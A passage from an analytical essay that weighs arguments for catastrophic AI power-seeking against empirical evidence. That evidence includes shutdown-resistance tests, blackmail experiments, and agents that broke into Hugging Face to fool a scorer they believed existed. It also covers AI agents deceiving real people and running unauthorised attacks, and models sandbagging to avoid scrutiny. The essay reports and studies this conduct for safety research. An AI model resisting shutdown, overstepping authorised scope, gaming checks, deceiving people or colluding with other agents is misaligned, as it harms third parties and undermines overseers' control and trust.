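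Cappelen and colleagues add that convergence may be more dangerous if people treat AI badly. Developers might constantly destroy AI systems to replace them with better ones, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals. An AI in that position would have little to lose from a failed rebellion. Cappelen and colleagues divide the danger into three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe follows if both are true. If these were 50%, 40% and 20%, for example, multiplying them would give 4%. They claim only that this reasoning lowers the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points, which is much less than P5 requires.

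### Short horizons, similar values and many AIs

Grace doubts that many AIs would care enough about the distant future to want control of the world. For example, someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend it gathering resources to invest in playing better. People plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI with such long-term goals.

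The best reply is that a catastrophe might not require a very long horizon. If an agent could seize what it needed within a few months, that could help it complete a two-year project, and companies do want AI for projects of that length. Short horizons would still make people safer. A misaligned AI with long-term goals can behave well until it has a good chance to seize power, but an AI that cares only about next week doesn't have time to wait. If it tries to seize power, it will probably try before it is strong enough to succeed, and people can learn from the attempt.

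Grace also argues that slightly wrong values might do little harm. People's values probably differ even after a lot of reflection, so if an AI's values fell within the human range, letting it decide the future would be no worse than letting other people decide. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. If an AI had all of them except boredom, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares this omission to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face. Programs that learn from many photographs almost never make faces without noses, and she thinks an AI could learn human values equally well.

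This argument is persuasive for an AI that imitates what people usually do. But an AI that searches for the best outcome by its own standards may find a rare case where its values and ours lead to very different choices. A program that generates typical faces avoids this problem because it never has to find the one image that best matches its model of a face. Grace also makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the intended values so that people will release it, since such an AI could have almost any goal.

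Her third objection is that a takeover would be hard in a world of many AI systems, most of them doing the work people gave them. She says that ruling the universe would probably help her find romance, but would be so difficult and take so many resources that the idea is laughable. Whether a takeover would be worthwhile for an AI depends on how much easier it would be for the AI than for her, and nobody has measured that.

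Cappelen and colleagues, responding to a suggestion from Dung, give a simple model of how having many AIs might protect people. Suppose each AI has a 60% chance of being aligned. If a single AI dominates the world, there is a 60% chance that people keep everything and a 40% chance that they lose everything. If there are thousands of AIs that bargain peacefully, about 60% of them are aligned, and people end up with about 60% of the world's resources. Most people would much prefer this to the gamble with a single AI.

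They also acknowledge that the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, that the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity even if the others tried to prevent it, and that the aligned ones might be weaker because of the alignment tax. Another weakness is that the model treats each AI's alignment as independent of the others'. Thousands of copies of one AI would probably all be aligned or all be misaligned, so people would again be risking everything on whether that AI is aligned. Bales and colleagues note that having many AIs could even help AI take power, because software is easy to copy and the copies might cooperate.

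### What would the AI have to be able to do?

To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to be likely to succeed despite everything people and other AI systems did to stop it. Grace argues that being smarter than any person would not be enough. In her example, a Stone Age genius might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans because he benefits from other people's knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, including years after the brilliant John von Neumann joined. A single AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann could not have replaced all those people.

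Bales and colleagues describe three ways AI could gain enough power. It might become vastly better than people at tasks such as designing weapons or spreading misinformation. A huge number of AIs might work together. Or people might hand over power voluntarily, as an army would if it let AI control its drones. The second possibility answers much of Grace's objection. Dung points out that anyone with enough computers to train a powerful model will probably have enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies, more than the whole staff of the Manhattan Project. Grace accepts that enough AIs could take over together, but adds that it matters how much of their work would serve their own goals rather than their users'.

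She also objects that the same argument seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power and can do far more than any individual, but few people expect them to disempower everyone. Carlsmith mentions one answer in a footnote: corporations depend on people, so human abilities and values limit what they do. The same limit applies to an export agent that needs dockers, but an AI that could do without people would be close to having the near-absolute power at which Tarsney finds convergence a better guide.

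The public evidence in late 2026 does not show that any AI has reached this level. Crawford reports that the Alignment Research Center tested early versions of GPT-4 before its release in 2023 and found them ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. That result is badly out of date, since the best agents can now carry out long software tasks and exploit security flaws in real computer systems. But no published evaluation has shown that an AI could defeat a determined human response, or run the power stations and chip factories it needs. It is hard to tell how far away such an AI is, because most evaluations test separate skills over hours or days. Cappelen and colleagues also cite research in which models pretended to be worse at tasks to avoid closer scrutiny, so some models may be more capable than they appear.

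## What do tests and incidents with AI systems show?

Current AI systems can provide evidence about P3 and P4 without being strong enough to threaten humanity. If both premises are true, an agent that gets stuck on a hard task should already show some tendency to gather access, avoid interruption and get round anyone in its way. Researchers reported such behaviour in staged tests in 2025. In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations while being tested.

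The same behaviour can have different causes. Suppose the export agent locks its managers out of its account after learning that they will cancel it at noon. On the *task reading*, it does this because exports won't double if it stops, which is the reasoning in P3 and P4. On the *habit reading*, training rewarded it so often for getting past obstacles that it now works round any interruption, even one that doesn't affect exports. On the *role-play reading*, it is acting a part. It may be copying what AIs in novels and films do when people threaten to switch them off, or it may take the threat for a puzzle it is meant to solve.

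The managers lose access whichever reading is right, and more than one can be right at once. But the readings lead to different forecasts. If the task reading is right, agents with very different goals should behave this way, and should do it more effectively as they get better at planning. A habit could be just as harmful, but developers might remove it by changing what they reward. Role-play might stop when the surroundings no longer resemble a story.

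### A shutdown notice during a maths test

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad considers a test by Palisade Research the most comprehensive so far of whether models resist shutdown. Palisade, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, first reported results in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

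Thorstad finds it unsurprising that the models kept working, since nobody had asked them to accept the shutdown. The more interesting runs are those in which the instructions did tell them to comply. In these, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted the maths lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over literally everything else.

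Researchers at Google DeepMind studied a similar set-up and concluded that unclear instructions explained much of the behaviour. They used a stricter standard, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. That rose to 84% when the researchers told it beforehand that it must allow a shutdown, and to 100% when they also said that this took priority over the maths and explained how to comply. It still always complied when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The clearer instructions worked equally well on two OpenAI models.

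In another version, the request to shut down came only after the model had handed in its answers, and all three models complied every time. This supports the view that models resisted shutdown in order to finish the maths, because a model that wanted to survive for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist. Palisade's researchers also attribute the behaviour largely to something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general wish to survive.

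There are also signs that Gemini was role-playing. The reasoning it wrote while deciding what to do often mentioned that the situation might be a trick. In a third of the runs in which it failed to comply immediately, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. The same was true of 89% of the smaller number of failures after an advance warning.

The tests support a narrow form of P3, in which staying in operation helps a model complete its task. They provide much less support for P4, because one clear sentence nearly always stopped the models from trying to stay in operation. A defender of the argument can answer that the sentence dealt only with shutdown, and that nobody can forbid every other useful but unwelcome step in advance. The DeepMind researchers don't claim that their wording would work in other situations.

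### Blackmail and loyalty to other models

In one of Anthropic's experiments, its model Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, examined this behaviour in a range of models.

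In the most informative version, the instructions gave the model no particular goal, and the emails said that its replacement would have the same priorities and differ only in performing better. A model that cared only about its task had little to gain from staying on, but most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so losing them must be bad for it. Others distrusted what the emails said about the replacement, declared that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that allowed blackmail. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the causes were a mix of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

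Role-play is a serious alternative explanation for the blackmail. The emails contain a secret, a deadline and a villain, as many thrillers do, and a model trained on thrillers can presumably predict what comes next. If the model was role-playing, the behaviour could still be dangerous, since a real office can also contain an affair and a deadline. But it would be poor evidence that agents with different goals converge on protecting themselves.

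Researchers at the University of California have since studied cases in which models act to preserve other models. According to Fortune (2026), they suggest that the models may be copying the human urge to protect loved ones, or even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Preserving another model is not on Bostrom's list of convergent means, and it would help a model with its own task only in special circumstances. If this behaviour comes from human writing, some apparent self-preservation may too.

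### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the most detailed public account of what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

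OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. The instructions made clear that no other route would count. But ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to solve that way. They had not intended this, and the agents didn't know it at the start.

OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart. Some of the agents with impossible exercises found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent" and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

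Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. However, they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained the wrong way. They started several large projects to fool the scorer, and some of them hoped that private data at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers. Most agents had several motives:

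| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Login details or computer systems that the group could share | 66 |
| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

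The task reading fits much of this. Nearly all the agents connected the attack to passing their exercises, and two thirds also wanted access that would be useful for many purposes, as we would expect from P3. Some weighed risks and benefits closely. One agent abandoned an experiment on the scorer shortly before handing in its work, because the experiment might spoil the agent's own result and offered very little benefit.

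But the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't checking how they obtained their answers, so they could have passed just by submitting them. They attacked a company to get past an obstacle that didn't exist. An agent acts on what it believes will help, so a mistaken agent can be dangerous even when the best plan is harmless.

The incident also bears on P4, because the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. In the shutdown tests, models usually complied when given a clear instruction. The instructions in this incident were also clear, but many agents worked hard to get round them. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond what it was supposed to do, then decided to continue because its exercise was impossible and other agents were already taking part.

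Some agents held back. One called the attack malicious and refused to join. Another kept its stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request some data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. But the agents seldom acted on their concerns. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

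The rate of misconduct depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total, but most of the others never found the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The second rate is better evidence of how such agents behave when they have an opportunity, although it covers only agents that had already spent hours among others looking for ways to cheat.

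The agents showed less self-preservation than a reader of Omohundro might expect. Many volunteered for experiments that could end their runs. One had a large budget left but had already seen its answer in a way it thought the scorer would detect. It concluded that it had almost no chance of success and that sacrificing itself was rational. This fits the claim that agents value staying in operation only as a means to their goals, since survival is worth little to an agent that expects to fail anyway.

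The task reading doesn't explain why the agent wanted to help the others, since its exercise gave it no reason to. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have carried over to the message board. OpenAI has also said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If this ever helped them earn rewards, it wouldn't be surprising if they learned to look for other agents and join in. The investigators had no mandate to find out how the behaviour arose in training.

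Role-play seems less important in this case than in the blackmail tests, because several agents described Hugging Face's systems, or the people they might contact, as real. Still, the agents soon developed their own vocabulary of teams, vetoes and sacrifice on the message board, and an agent that joined later and read a few hundred messages may have picked up a role from them.

The records are limited evidence of motive. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. The researchers caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some causes of its behaviour.

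### Deceiving people outside the test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had already found that smaller breaches were common. AISI counts a model as cheating if it takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action to achieve its task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which every model tried to cheat at least occasionally. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, models often failed to admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

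In late July, agents in an AISI test began to target real people. Their task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't allowed to attack. AISI had given them open internet access so they could download tools, but didn't say what else they could or couldn't use it for.

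AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The runs were not fully independent, though, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

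In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look innocent. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

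AISI adopts the task reading, at least as the basic explanation. It says that the agent was trying to complete its task and that deception was a by-product. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive strangers, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. This is a good example of what P2 describes, because the instructions left something open that people took for granted, and the agent either didn't share the assumption or didn't act on it.

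The misbehavior has other possible causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. An agent in that position might reasonably think it had to break one instruction or another. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI also says the evidence is mixed on when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, deceiving him was more like bluffing in a game.

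### Newer models, conflicting results

AISI later tested pre-release versions of newer models in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, it had also given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI designed these conditions to bring out the behaviour, so the 29.2% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use.

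The figures also combine willingness with skill:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

If Astra and Sol had each attempted the attack in 40% of runs, success rates of 73% and 16% would produce the two results. Astra is more capable, so skill may explain some of the difference. But AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate, so it probably also attempted the attack more often.

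Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that scope. Astra seems to have had some concern for permission, since an agent with no scruples would have little reason to ask. But in these runs the concern was too weak to stop it from choosing a convenient interpretation of the reply.

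OpenAI, by contrast, says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of whether a model goes beyond its limits when given a difficult or impossible task. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives the results as 48.2% for Sol without its usual safeguards and 0.0% for Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI left the less flattering independent findings out of its launch announcement, though it included them in its technical document on the model.

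Both results could be correct. OpenAI may have taught Astra to respect boundaries in situations like the one at Hugging Face without teaching it to do so everywhere. That would suggest that training can remove a known bad behaviour without preventing new ones. Astra may also have recognised one of the tests and adjusted its behaviour. AISI names this as the main limitation of its result, and the same doubt applies to a score of zero.

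In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This suggests that the problem survived another round of training, but without details of the tests it is weak evidence for any of the three readings. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra around mid-November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

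AISI next tested what these models can do when people authorise an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the target as a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The models received only an objective. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, during which the model formed hypotheses, tested them and built tools.

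This is direct evidence for P1 and for the part of P2 about means, since people gave an AI a short instruction to achieve something hard and left the plan to it. It isn't evidence for P4, because the attack was the task. It has limited bearing on P5, because the network had automatic defences but no security staff, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An attack on people who fight back for months would be a much harder test.

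### From resisting shutdown to causing a catastrophe

Thorstad sets out an "Empirical Argument" that starts from results like these. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, so without substantial intervention some future ones probably will too. From this, its supporters infer that some future systems will probably resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad thinks few people would dispute the claims about present and future resistance in *some* situations. He doubts the last step, and gives four reasons based on Palisade's experiment:

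- The models were solving maths problems, so carrying on did no significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from Grok 4, one model out of thirteen.
- Clearer instructions, or an explanation of why people wanted the shutdown, removed the resistance in DeepMind's version.

The incidents that came to light in July weaken several of these doubts, at least as doubts about unwanted instrumental behaviour in general. Agents broke into a real company and tried to deceive real people. Models from more than one developer did so on different tasks, and The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents also had clear instructions.

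But those agents weren't refusing to shut down. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noted that their login details had stopped working. One decided to wait, and another told the message board that the route was closed. They also weren't knowingly about to cause a catastrophe. One agent's refusal to delete Hugging Face's machines is a small sign that the size of the harm can matter to a model even after it has broken the rules. No experiment has shown whether a capable agent would stop if it understood that continuing would disempower humanity.

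Thorstad also warns that removing shutdown resistance can be expensive. He discusses an experiment by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained small agents to collect coins on a grid. An agent could press a button to delay its shutdown and so make the game longer. The researchers wanted it to be equally likely to choose a short game or a long one, and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever it chose. They measured its usefulness as

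Usefulness = Σ_l P(l) × (expected coins in a game of length l) / (most coins possible in a game of length l)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's game has length l. The agents learned to do nearly as well as possible on both counts. But suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers two. An agent that picks each length half the time and collects everything gets full marks for usefulness, while averaging 1.5 coins. An ordinary agent presses the button every time and gets 2. If the long game offered 100 coins, the averages would be 50.5 and 100.

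The loss is an alignment tax, and Thorstad questions whether it is worth accepting before anyone has shown that resistance would be widespread and dangerous. The Hugging Face attack suggests another limitation, which is that an agent that does not aim to prolong its run could still break into other people's computers to succeed in the time it has.

### Telling the readings apart

Researchers could learn more by changing one feature of a test at a time and seeing whether the misconduct continues:

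| Change to the test | If it is a means to the task | If it is a habit | If it is role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows that the forbidden step can't help with its task | It stops | It continues | It continues while the story still calls for it |
| The model gets unfamiliar tasks for which the same step is useful | It appears in most of them | It appears mainly in tasks that resemble training | It depends on the story |
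| Developers retrain the model without rewarding the suspected habit, but keep its planning ability | It changes little | It becomes much rarer | It changes little |
| Dull details replace the dramatic ones, with the same incentives | It changes little | It changes little | It becomes much rarer |

When DeepMind moved the shutdown request to after the maths, the misconduct stopped. In a similar test by Anthropic, which gave the models no goal, most continued the misconduct. The likeliest explanation is that the two tests brought out different things, so it would be a mistake to look for one cause of everything people call shutdown resistance.

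To apply the first change to the Hugging Face attack, researchers could truthfully tell the agents that the scorer checks only the answer, then see whether any still attacked outside systems. If most stopped, that would support the task reading. If they kept collecting login details they no longer needed, they would look more like the agent that kept collecting keys after opening every chest.

Only developers can easily change a model's training. According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to investigate which motives drove the most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them, preferably with independent researchers. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues could not rerun any part of the attack with the model that carried out most of it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model, and said its own researchers could not use it either.
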